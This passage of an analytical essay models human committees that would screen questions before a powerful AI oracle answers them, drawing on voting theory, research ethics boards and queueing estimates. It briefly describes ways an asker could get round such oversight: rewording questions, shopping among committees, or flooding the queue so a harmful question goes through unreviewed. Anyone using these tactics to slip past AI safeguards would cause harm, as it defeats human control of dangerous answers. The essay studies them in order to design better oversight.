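Suppose each of the seven reviewers follows a specialist adviser half the time, and that the adviser also recognises 80% of dangerous questions. Each reviewer still objects to 80% of them overall. When the adviser sees the danger, each reviewer objects with probability 0.9, and a majority almost always blocks the question. When the adviser misses it, that probability falls to 0.4, and the majority approves the question 71% of the time. Overall, the panel misses about 14% of dangerous questions, compared with 3.3% if the reviewers were independent. Adding reviewers would eventually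 raise the miss rate towards 20%, because a very large panel would miss a danger whenever the adviser did.

The adviser does less damage to a large panel if reviewers follow him less often. When he misses a danger, each reviewer objects with probability 0.8(1 − π), which is above one half if π is below 0.375. A very large panel that decides by majority would then nearly always overrule him. Asking reviewers to record a view before they hear from the adviser might help keep π low.

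### Dangers that nobody on the panel sees

A shared blind spot is an extreme form of dependence. Suppose no reviewer can see the danger in 5% of dangerous questions, and nobody objects to them. Any rule that approves a question when nobody objects will let these through, so the false approval rate can't fall below 5%. Under the four-objection rule, the panel approves all of these and 3.3% of the other dangerous questions, or 8.2% in total. Under the single-objection rule, the total is 5.001%.

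In practice, reviewers would sometimes object to a blind-spot question for a mistaken reason. If they did so as often as they object to harmless questions, the single-objection rule would stop about half of the blind-spot questions, but only because it stops about half of all questions that look harmless.

Blind spots make unanimous approval much less reassuring. If all seven reviewers are independent and have no blind spot, a question they all approve has about a 1 in 37 million chance of being dangerous. With the 5% blind spot, the chance is about 1 in 9,600. This agrees with the more realistic versions of Condorcet's theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which larger groups are more reliable but even an enormous one goes wrong when the evidence is misleading.

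In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues show that more agreement can be weaker evidence. In their example, a witness at a fair police line-up picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, but 1% of line-ups are so biased that a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses all pick the suspect. It falls as more witnesses agree, because a long run of agreement is more likely in a biased line-up.

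The same caution applies to panels of AI reviewers. Asking 50 language models instead of seven people would be cheap, but models with similar training may share the same errors. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a user who sees only the votes can't tell a panel that is unanimously wrong from one that is unanimously right. It would be better to give a new place on the panel to someone with different knowledge. A toxicologist might halve the chance that every member misses the same problem, even where adding another 20 AI safety engineers would not reduce it.

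### A small risk over many questions

Let p be the probability that any one question is dangerous and the panel approves it. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one such mistake in N questions is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For the panel with no blind spot, where one question in 1,000 is dangerous, p under the four-objection rule is 0.001 × 0.033, or about 1 in 30,000. The chance of at least one false approval is about 3% after 1,000 questions, 28% after 10,000 and 96% after 100,000.

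The single-objection rule looks much safer. A panel using it could review about 54 million questions before a false approval became more likely than not. With the 5% blind spot, that number falls to about 14,000.

Operators could work out p from the total risk they are willing to accept. To keep the chance of any false approval in 100,000 questions to 1%, they would need p to be about 1 in 10 million. The panel could then miss only one dangerous question in 10,000. Voting rules can help with dangers that at least some reviewers recognise, but the panel could meet this target only if dangers that no reviewer recognises were also extremely rare.

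Mistakes may also come in clusters. If reviewers misunderstand one method of making toxins, they may wrongly approve 20 questions about it in a month and make no other mistake for years. For the same average number of false approvals, clustering makes a given period less likely to contain any, but it gives an asker many dangerous answers at once.

### Asking another committee

The same formula applies when someone takes one dangerous question to several committees. If ten committees each use the four-objection rule and judge independently, the chance that at least one approves the question is 1 − 0.967^10, or about 29%. With 20 committees it is about 49%. Someone could get a similar advantage by sending reworded versions of the question to a single committee, if it judged each version as new.

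Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain the general problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead with something, the person who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. In their model, each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, a single person would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, and at least one of four people would do so about 50% of the time.

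The unilateralist's curse is the reverse of Condorcet's theorem. In a majority vote, the outcome depends on the middle estimate, which tends to become more accurate as independent people join. When any one person can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to become more inflated as people join.

Committees may also have different standards, in which case a careful asker needs only to find the most permissive one. An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), makes this point about countries. If everyone obeys national law, the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it. One strict committee would therefore do little good if a lax one gave access to the same oracle, or to another as capable.

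A committee that knew others might receive the same question could demand a larger margin of safety. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, the best policy for each of four independent decision-makers is to act only if its own estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. It would be simpler to assign each asker to one committee, or to have all the committees vote together. The committees would at least need to tell each other, in secret, about refusals.

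### Harm that cannot be undone

A false refusal can usually be corrected, because the asker can appeal or try again next year. But nobody can withdraw the recipe for a pandemic virus once it has spread. This is the best reason for letting a single reviewer block a question, and the table supports that rule when h is large enough. If a typical harmless answer is worth $1,000, the single-objection rule is best when a false approval costs between about $1 billion and $37 billion on average. That average includes dangerous answers that nobody misuses. If one in 2,000 led to a pandemic costing $10 trillion and the others did no harm, the average would be $5 billion.

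Blind spots undermine this argument. With the 5% blind spot, tightening the rule from three objections to one reduces false approvals only from 5.4% to 5.0%, while false refusals rise from 2.6% to 52%. That trade is worthwhile only if a false approval is very costly, but once h exceeds about 18,000b, or $18 million in this example, the dangers nobody can see make it better to refuse every question. In this model, a rule of one or two objections is therefore never best. If reviewers sometimes objected to blind-spot questions by mistake, those stricter rules would be best only when h was between about 12,000b and 20,000b.

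Operators could refuse all questions on one subject, such as making pathogens spread more easily, and let the panel vote on the rest. If only one question in a million on some subject were dangerous, the threshold for refusing everything on it would rise to about 18 million harmless answers.

Near-unanimity also gives a lot of power to the most nervous or stubborn reviewer. If one of the seven objected to half of all harmless questions, the single-objection panel would refuse 73% of them and the four-objection panel less than 1%. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. They illustrate it with the Norse myth in which the god Baldr can return from the dead only if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses.

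Some reviewers may respond to this veto power by withholding their objections. Under the single-objection rule, a reviewer's objection changes the result only if the other six approve. If she trusts them to judge independently, she can work out that a question with six approvals and one objection has only about a 1 in a million chance of being dangerous. She may then decide that her doubt is probably mistaken and approve the question. If several reviewers reason this way, the panel can approve a question that worried most of them.

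Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) applies this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. It shows that unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise as the jury grows. A reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), adds communication and mistrials to the model. It finds general conditions under which jurors have no reason to hide their opinions and unanimity performs better than any other rule. A panel could meet some of those conditions by discussing questions before voting and sending unclear ones back for more information.

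Requiring near-unanimity may also block valuable work that most people distrust at first. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many important advances came from people, such as Galileo, who acted against the opinion of their time. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses this concession to argue against making people defer to the group. Such examples may be misleading, since successful rebels are easier to remember than failed ones. One person's mistake with an oracle that can design a pathogen can also affect far more people than a mistake by Galileo could have. Still, a rule that stopped half of all harmless questions would probably stop some very good ones, and people whose questions were refused might turn to an AI with no panel.

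A lone objection deserves more weight when the objector knows something the others don't. Suppose a toxicologist objects to half of all dangerous enzyme questions and only one in 1,000 harmless ones, while the other six reviewers can't tell the two apart. Her objection raises the chance that a question is dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3, and the six approvals don't lower it. Under the four-objection rule, the panel would still approve the question. It could instead let specialists block questions in their own field, provided they gave reasons that another specialist could check, and decide everything else by ordinary majority.

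## Research ethics boards: consistency, cost and effect

Nobody has yet run a panel that approves questions for an oracle, so nobody knows how often its members would be wrong. Research ethics boards have been approving and refusing studies in advance for more than fifty years. Yampolskiy and Fox modeled their AI research boards on the American kind, the institutional review board (IRB), which they believed had worked. Researchers have since measured how much ethics boards disagree and how long they take, but have hardly measured how much harm the boards prevent.

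### How a board works

In 1932, the U.S. Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began to record the natural course of syphilis in hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that required institutions to set up institutional review boards (IRBs) if they wanted federal health money for research on people. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, traces the present system to that law. Approval in advance would not have been enough at Tuskegee, because doctors had no penicillin in 1932 and someone would have had to review the study again in 1943, when it was the standard treatment.

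An IRB has at least five members from varied backgrounds, and members may not review a study in which they have a conflict of interest. Before approving a study, the board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants and that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. It must also find that the researchers will choose participants fairly, tell them enough to decide whether to take part, and keep their data confidential. The board can approve a study, refuse it or ask for changes.

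How much scrutiny a study gets depends on its risk:

- **Exempt** studies, such as anonymous surveys, need no review by the board. Federal guidance says that someone who knows the regulations well should decide whether a study is exempt, and that this person should not be the researcher.
- **Expedited** review is for listed kinds of study that involve minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or in a routine medical examination. One experienced member can do it alone.
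- **Full** review is for riskier studies. A majority of the members must meet, including at least one who is not a scientist, and a majority of those present must vote to approve.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an expedited reviewer can approve a study, but only the full board can refuse one. A lone reviewer's false refusal therefore goes to the full board, while a false approval usually stands, although the other members must be told about the approval. An oracle's panel might want the opposite rule, letting one member refuse a question but only the full panel approve it, for any subject on which a single false approval could be disastrous.

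Few studies reach the full board. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 67% of reviews in the 2026 fiscal year were exempt, 23% were expedited and 3% went to the full board, according to the university's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). A medical school does more risky research, but Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) reports that only 9 of the 122 new studies its medical campus decided on in the third quarter of 2026 needed full review.

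This sorting works because researchers describe in their plan what they will do to people. If a study consists of an anonymous survey, a reviewer can be fairly sure that nobody will get an injection. A reviewer can be much less sure what an oracle will answer from the wording of a question, so a similar "exempt" category would be safe only for questions with a short list of possible replies, or questions that anybody could already answer from a library.

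### One study at 43 sites

Goldman and Katz (1982), in *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards*, sent the same three flawed research plans, with flawed consent forms, to boards at large American universities. The 22 boards that took part differed widely in how they applied ethical, methodological and consent standards. The design is good because the investigators knew the flaws beforehand and could tell a lax review from a careful one. In most comparisons of boards, nobody knows what the right decision was.

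Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) sought permission to observe primary care at 43 clinics for American veterans, and reported each site's response in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to a full board, and one refused it as too risky. Two sites picked at random would have chosen the same one of these four responses only 56% of the time.

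In one multi-site study, ethics board approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The research team spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months seeking approval, or roughly 109 hours per site. Boards at twelve sites asked for provisions that directly increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

The veterans' sites all worked under the same federal rules and still differed, which suggests that written criteria leave plenty of room for disagreement. The dual-use experts in the student competition study, who had no comparable rules, might therefore have disagreed even with them. On the most important decision, 42 of the 43 sites let the study go ahead, as one would expect with a study that posed little danger. This result doesn't show how often boards would agree about a dangerous study.

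Disagreement between committees also doesn't show which one is right. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) discusses a five-country study whose investigators complained that an overzealous committee had hampered the New Zealand part. Hunter points out that someone else could say only the New Zealanders had noticed the risks. Similarly, the one veterans' site that refused may have been confused, or it may have seen something that 42 others missed.

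Lidz and colleagues documented what board members discussed in 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions, and *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises the results. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. But half of the reviews did not compare risks and benefits, and 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not address ways of reducing that risk.

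Members may have weighed the risks privately before the meeting, so not discussing them there doesn't prove that they ignored them. Still, editing a consent form is easier than assessing risk. Anyone can see that a sentence is unclear, but judging whether a new drug might damage the liver takes expertise and is likely to end in uncertainty. An oracle's panel could easily spend its meetings on the wording of questions in the same way.

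### How long review takes

| Where and when | Full review | Expedited | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited organisations, 2022 | 42 days | 18 days | 10 days |
| Boston University medical campus, third quarter of 2026 | 22 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| Mount Sinai, New York, 2024 | 59 days | 62 days | not given |

These are median times for new studies. The top row shows an accrediting body's figures, as reported in Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* (2025), and the bottom row comes from Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report*.

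Triage doesn't always save time. At Mount Sinai, the median expedited review took slightly longer than the median full review, though the expedited median had been only 42 days the year before. At Boston, researchers waited two days longer to hear that a study was exempt than to get an expedited approval. The medians also don't show the longest waits. A quarter of Boston's full reviews took more than 41 days, and one took 109.

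Applicants account for part of the time a review takes. According to Hunter, applications in New South Wales in 2012 spent an average of 77 days in review, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers, who were presumably making the changes it had asked for. At Boston, the median full application spent 21 days with the board and only one with the investigator.

Commercial boards advertise much shorter times. Advarra, one of the largest, promises a full-board review of a new multi-site study four or five business days after submission, though approval comes later if members want changes.

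Researchers who use the boards complain less than one might expect. Boston's survey for the first half of 2026 covered 92 studies, and 91% of responses agreed that the review time was acceptable. Researchers whose studies the board had just approved may have been more likely to respond.

### Deaths from delay

Critics say these waits kill people by delaying useful treatments. The best-known estimate of these deaths comes from Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor. They used the ISIS-2 trial, which tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase on about 17,200 heart attack patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. The two drugs together cut vascular deaths in the first five weeks by 42%.

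British doctors could enrol a patient after merely mentioning that he would be taking part in research. American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400. Whitney and Schneider worked out what the slow American recruitment had cost in four steps:

1. American hospitals admitted 760,000 heart attack patients in 1987. About 31% would have been eligible for the drugs, which is 19,633 a month.
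2. The treatment saved about 5.6 of every 100 patients who received it.
3. If the United States had recruited as many patients each month as Britain, the trial would have finished eight months sooner.
4. Doctors gave the drugs to at most 1% of eligible patients before the trial and to 76% by 1998, so the result changed the treatment of about 75%.

Multiplying these together gives

19,633 × 0.056 × 8 × 0.75 ≈ 6,600 deaths.

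The published figure is 6,538, and the small difference comes from rounding. The estimate depends heavily on the third step. If the United States had matched the British rate per head of population instead, the trial would have ended 20 months sooner, and the estimate would rise to about 16,500. The trial's investigators put the delay at six months, which gives about 4,900.

Hunter objects that most of this delay came from asking patients for informed consent rather than from committees. He argues that researchers ought to ask for consent even if no regulation requires it. He is right that the estimate doesn't measure how long studies spend in review. But institutions probably add some of the length of a 1,750-word consent form to protect themselves, and a patient having a heart attack might give better consent after reading a short one.

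Using 77 days of committee review in the formula instead of eight months gives about 2,090 deaths. This figure combines an Australian delay with American patient numbers, so it describes neither country. It also assumes that the study awaiting approval is as valuable as ISIS-2, and few studies are. If a treatment turns out not to work, its trial can be delayed by a year without causing any deaths. If one study in 100 were as valuable as ISIS-2 and the rest were worthless, a 77-day wait would cause about 21 deaths per study on average.

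Hunter's main objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research, and the number of lives it saves, stays roughly the same. The delay to patients weakens this argument. If review holds up each treatment by 77 days, a laboratory that produces one new treatment a year will still produce one a year, with more projects unfinished at any given time, but patients will wait 77 days longer for every treatment.

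Any deaths that review prevents would have to be subtracted from the total, and nobody has counted those either. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarises a later book in which Whitney argues that the stricter American system in place since the 1990s prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. The evidence can't support such definite figures. Silberman and Kahn, in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, examined the studies of the burden that review places on researchers and concluded that it was real but that nobody could validly estimate its size.

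The same calculation would apply to an oracle. If a question led to a treatment that saved 100 lives a month, taking 42 days to approve it would lead to about 138 more deaths. Delaying most questions would do far less harm, but the panel wouldn't know which ones were urgent, for the same reason it wouldn't know which ones were dangerous.

### What boards might prevent

Defenders of ethics review say that voting records don't show most of its value, because researchers leave out whatever they expect a board to refuse and correct other problems when members point them out. A 1970s survey for a national commission set up by Congress found that researchers with more experience of review committees tended to submit better proposals. They may have learned from the committees, or they may just have been more experienced researchers.

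Hunter considers the evidence for these benefits weak and mostly indirect. He thinks the best evidence comes from a study of the letters that committees send to applicants, which show the kinds of harm committees try to prevent. Most of these harms were fairly minor, and preventing them counts as a benefit only if the committee was right to worry.

Deterrence is even harder to measure, because a plan that nobody submits leaves no record. Good studies that researchers abandon to avoid the paperwork also go unrecorded. The United States revised its rules in 2017 to exempt more kinds of study from review, and comparing complaints from participants in those studies before and after the change might help a little. If the number of complaints stayed the same, reviewing those studies probably achieved little.

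Most research on ethics boards has not measured how well they protect participants. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 studies of American boards. These covered who sat on the boards, how they worked and how much they varied, but not how well they protected participants. Four years later, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* collected 198 papers on ethics review in general. Of these, 74% assessed administrative processes, and only seven papers studied research participants.

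The US Government Accountability Office found that neither of the two federal agencies that oversee ethics boards, the Food and Drug Administration and the Office for Human Research Protections, had ever assessed how well boards protect people, although official bodies had been recommending it since the late 1990s. The agencies inspect boards to see whether they follow the rules, for example by keeping minutes and having enough members present. The Office for Human Research Protections carried out about seven inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. More than 1,600 organisations ran boards that it oversaw, so at that rate it would need over 200 years to inspect each of them once.

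GAO recommended that the health department look for ways to measure how effective boards are. This is difficult partly because a board is only one of several safeguards. If nobody gets hurt in a trial, the credit may belong to the board, the company's safety staff or a careful nurse. People also disagree about what a board should achieve. A federal advisory committee, SACHRP (2023), suggested a definition of a good board that includes careful deliberation, protecting participants, helping researchers and not imposing too much work. A board could improve on one of these by doing worse on another. The committee favoured more inspections, accreditation and training in the short term, but acknowledged that these are only proxies for effectiveness.

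The health department held meetings, and in October 2024 a panel of experts discussed four possible approaches. GAO has since marked its recommendation as implemented, even though the department adopted no new measure.

GAO's list of ideas included mock research plans, much like the ones Goldman and Katz sent out in 1982. If a board approved three of 20 plans with serious planted flaws, its estimated false approval rate would be 15%, though with so few plans the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%. An oracle's operators could similarly mix dangerous questions into the panel's ordinary work and see how many it caught. They would need many test questions and a way to ensure that none the panel approved ever reached the oracle. The test also couldn't reveal a blind spot that the panel shared with the question writers, who could include only dangers they knew about.

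### Language models as reviewers

AI might help boards that are slow and inconsistent. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2025), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to detect ethical concerns in medical research*, gave four language models seven case studies and asked, among other things, who should be eligible, what the risks were and whether a placebo was justified. The models gave similar answers on most points. With a single prompt, they did poorly in some cases on the placebo, the risks to participants and ways to reduce those risks, but further prompting improved their answers. The consent forms they wrote contained all the basic elements but used jargon and left out some risks.

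Those models are several generations old, and current ones would probably do much better. A fair test would still need agreed right answers, which the boards have never had. Researchers could train a model to imitate past decisions, but it would also learn the boards' preoccupation with consent forms.

A model could make review more consistent, since every applicant in the country could have the same reviewer, but every board that relied on it would share its blind spots. It would be safer to use models to look for problems that members missed and leave approvals to people. According to GAO, the FDA is exploring AI tools to help it inspect more boards, because visiting each one every five years would take about three times as many inspections as the agency does now.

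### From many boards to one

Until recently, a trial at 40 hospitals might need approval from 40 boards. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) argued for a single board for cancer trials. It quoted government inspectors who had found that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". In 2016, the National Institutes of Health announced that it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funded. Since January 2020, federal rules have required this for most federally funded research involving several American institutions. In 2022, the FDA proposed a similar requirement for the research it regulates.

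The case for a single board is strong. The veterans' study shows that local boards can duplicate a lot of work and differ in ways that make little sense. Silberman and Kahn found most of the evidence on burdens too thin to use, but they did judge review by several local boards likely to be burdensome.

Time savings are less certain. A hospital still has to process a request to rely on the outside board and carry out its own checks. Mount Sinai's *ISMMS 2025 Annual Dashboard Report* lists 305 such requests in 2025, with a median time of 34 days to confirm the arrangement and 82 days to reach a determination letter. In 2024, the median time to a letter was 91 days, compared with 59 for a full review by Mount Sinai's own board. Handing over the review doesn't remove the wait, though the comparison isn't like for like because trials that involve many hospitals may be more complicated.

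Replacing many boards with one removed the chance that another board would notice a flaw. If each board independently had a 20% chance of spotting a certain flaw, at least one of 43 would almost certainly find it, while a single board would miss it 80% of the time. Under the old system, though, the extra boards gave less protection than these figures suggest, because a board that refused a study kept it out of only its own hospital. The study went ahead everywhere else unless somebody passed the warning on.

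That partial protection is useful in an ordinary drug trial, because patients at the hospital that refused don't receive the drug. It would be nearly useless with an oracle, where the unilateralist's curse applies and one approval is enough to produce the answer. Second opinions from other panels would help only if a serious objection from any panel blocked the question everywhere, at least until the others had considered the objection.

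Relying on one board also makes its quality matter more, because a careless board puts all 43 sites at risk instead of one. Independent boards, which have no tie to the institutions doing the research, reviewed 25% of the investigational drug research in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Mergers reduced the number of such boards. GAO noted that an institution that has to rely on an outside board has no way to judge its quality. In an earlier undercover test, a commercial board approved a made-up medical device.

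### Participants and everyone else

An IRB protects a study's participants, who are particular people who can read a consent form, refuse to sign it or drop out later. If something goes wrong, it usually harms them first, and the researchers are there to see it. A panel that approved questions would have to protect anyone the answer might harm. It could not ask all those people for their consent, and it might never find out who they were.

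Under federal regulations, IRBs weighing the risks of a study should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge it produces. Those effects are the kind of harm that a question panel would worry about most. A board reviewing a trial of a drug to make people talk freely would consider the drug's effects on the volunteers, but not how a secret police force might later use it. The rule keeps boards from blocking research because they dislike where it might lead. It also means that IRBs have gained very little experience of judging information hazards in fifty years of decisions.

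IRBs also start from agreed principles, which the Belmont Report of 1979 listed as respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Regulators turned these into specific findings that a board has to make. Boards still apply them differently, but a researcher who is refused can argue about whether the board was right under the rules. Writers on oracles have offered a few competing standards, such as whether a human could answer the question unaided or whether people could reverse the consequences. A panel would have to choose among them before it could be consistent.

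The greatest difference is that an IRB can revise its decision after a study starts. It must review riskier studies again at least once a year, and any changes to them need its approval. At Mount Sinai in 2025, first reviews of new studies made up only 12% of the 9,363 submissions that its own boards handled. The rest included 4,991 modifications, 2,420 yearly reviews and 794 reports of new information, such as an unexpected injury. If one of those reports is alarming enough, the board can stop the study before anyone else takes part.

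Boards have often made poor use of this power. The 2002 article on cancer trials called the review of ongoing research minimal and often perfunctory. The ethicist Arthur Caplan, quoted in *Should IRBs Monitor Research More Strictly*, complained that boards spent their time on "paper promises" and almost none checking whether researchers kept them. He wanted boards to review a random sample of plans and use the time they saved for enforcement.

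Once an oracle has answered a question, the panel has no ongoing study to stop. It could still follow Caplan's advice in part, by picking some approved questions at random each year and finding out what people had done with the answers. This would come too late for anyone already harmed, but it would give the panel some idea of which kinds of question it had misjudged, if the askers told the truth and any harm had become apparent by then.

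## How many questions a committee can handle, and how fast

When an ethics board takes 42 days to review a study, the application presumably sits in a queue for most of that time. A panel that approved questions for an oracle would have a queue too, and the wait would depend heavily on how much spare time its members had.

### Waiting times near full capacity

Suppose seven reviewers meet for 40 hours a week and spend an average of two hours on each question, so that they can clear 20 a week. If they can clear μ questions a week and λ arrive, the mean time from submission to decision is

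W = 1/(μ − λ).

This standard result for the simplest kind of queue holds if questions arrive at random at a steady average rate below μ, the panel takes them one at a time in order of arrival, and nobody gives up waiting. Review times must also follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones.

| Questions arriving each week | Mean time to a decision | Average number of unfinished questions | One asker in 20 waits longer than |
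|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 weeks | 1 | 0.3 weeks |
| 15 | 0.2 weeks | 3 | 0.6 weeks |
| 18 | 0.5 weeks | 9 | 1.5 weeks |
| 19.5 | 2 weeks | 39 | 6 weeks |

Going from 18 questions a week to 19.5 adds 8% to the work and makes the average wait four times as long. At 20 or more a week, the queue keeps growing. If 22 arrived each week, the panel would have a backlog of about 100 questions after a year, and a new question would wait more than five weeks. A panel that wanted to answer within a day would have to be idle about a quarter of the time, and its funders might mistake that idle time for waste.

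A few very hard questions can do as much damage as a heavy workload. If S is the time one review takes and E means an average, the mean wait before a review begins is

λE[S²] / 2(1 − λE[S]).

Because S is squared, long reviews add far more to the delay than their share of the total hours would suggest. Suppose 99 questions in 100 take an hour to review and the other one takes 101 hours. The average is still two hours, but with 18 questions a week the mean time to a decision rises from half a week to nearly six weeks, mostly because easy questions wait behind hard ones. If a second panel took the hard questions, the easy ones would take about an hour and a half each, including the wait. That would cost another seven salaries, and somebody would have to identify the hard questions before they were reviewed.

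Operators also have to decide what happens when the panel misses a deadline. If the question goes to the oracle automatically, a dishonest asker can swamp the panel with harmless questions so that a harmful one gets through unreviewed. If a missed deadline counts as a refusal, the same tactic can block everyone else's questions. Limiting how many questions each asker may have in the queue would help with both problems.

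### A month on one proof

Two hours might be enough to judge a question about eight existing drugs, but judging a hard answer can take much longer. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five physicists and mathematicians agreed to examine it, including David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Arthur Jaffe, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem.

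The reviewers had a great advantage because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They still had to check whether the theorem in the Lean file was the one OpenAI had announced. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the file's definitions with the standard ones and hoped to release the Lean proof the following week. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the version for human readers ran to 1,147 pages and would be released later. According to a later article by Lausson, the committee announced on 9 November that it was putting the proof online, though part was still missing.

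By 25 November, 30 days after the announcement, Douglas and colleagues had reported on their check of the first submission. The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The reviewers wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it used.

They haven't published how many hours this took. If each of the five spent 40 hours on it, a quarter of a working month, the total would be 200 hours. That is about 14 times the 14 hours that seven reviewers spend in total on a question that takes each of them two hours. The committee was reviewing answers for errors and missing credit. People judging danger could have skipped many of the technical details, but they would have had no program to settle the main point.

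The committee had meanwhile received more material. The committee argued that a short, fixed delay before release was worthwhile, but that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. It would hold nothing back until physicists had discussed the matter, so it released everything else it had from OpenAI and marked each item as unassessed. It also invited other people to submit work on the subject, but could not promise to review all of it.

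OpenAI had released far more material than this in October. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems the company's model had attempted. About half were still unverified when OpenAI released them. If each family took five experts a month to review, the total would be 155 person-years. Most of the results are surely easier to judge than Yang–Mills, but even a tenth of that time would be a lot to ask of the few specialists who could do it.

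Approving the 4,000 problems in advance would have taken less work. At 14 hours each, they would have required 56,000 hours, or a year's work for about 31 people. Much of that time would have gone to problems the model then failed to solve. Reviewing questions in advance is therefore most efficient when the oracle nearly always succeeds. When it often fails, reviewers can save time by reviewing only the questions that produce an answer, provided they can keep the answer secure.

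A computer-checked proof can also be far too long to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November was a Lean file reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. Mathematicians need to read only the definitions and the final statement, because the computer checks the proof. Safety reviewers would have no such shortcut for an equally long chemical plant design.

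### Hundreds of questions, or billions

If people used an oracle only for very important questions, a committee could easily keep up. Three hundred questions a year at 14 hours each would take 4,200 hours, less than three full-time employees work in a year. At $200 an hour, the review would cost $840,000 a year, far less than it costs to train a leading AI model. With about six questions arriving each week, our panel of seven would decide most of them the same day.

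Even reviews as large as the Yang–Mills one would be possible. If each of the 300 questions took five experts a full month, the work would occupy 125 people for a year. Finding them would be harder than paying them. Questions from across science could be shared among many groups of specialists, but 300 about one branch of virology would overload the same few people, most of whom would have colleagues among the askers.

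Current use is on a much larger scale. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The latest daily message count is from mid-2025. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT then had some 700 million weekly users, and that people were sending it more than 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 29,000 a second.

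The number is probably much higher now. At the same rate per person, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day. They may well send more, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

Reviewing a million questions a day would take 14 million hours of work daily, or 1.75 million people on eight-hour shifts with no days off. With weekends free, it would take 2.45 million. Reviewing 2.5 billion messages a day in the same way, without days off, would take 4.4 billion people, more than half the world's population. If one person spent ten seconds on each message, the work would take about 870,000 people, but ten seconds is barely long enough to read a question.

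Most of these messages are requests for help with an email or a recipe, and nobody has suggested that a committee should read them. But dangerous questions are mixed in with them, often sent by people who have good reason to make their questions look ordinary. A committee that can handle a few hundred questions therefore depends on some earlier step to pick out the ones it should review.

### Exempting whole classes

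The simplest kind of triage is to let some classes of question through without review. American regulators did this with experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee in 1974. The first guidelines, in 1976, banned a few kinds of experiment and prescribed safety measures for the rest. From 1979, NIH exempted more and more of the routine work, and within a few years local biosafety committees were handling most of what remained.

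The national committee later repeated the pattern with gene therapy. It first discussed every proposed trial, then narrowed its attention to novel ones in the 1990s, and stopped reviewing individual trials in 2019.

Biologists had good reason to relax the rules. They had done many experiments without any sign of the feared epidemics, and they had tested the danger directly. In one study, researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

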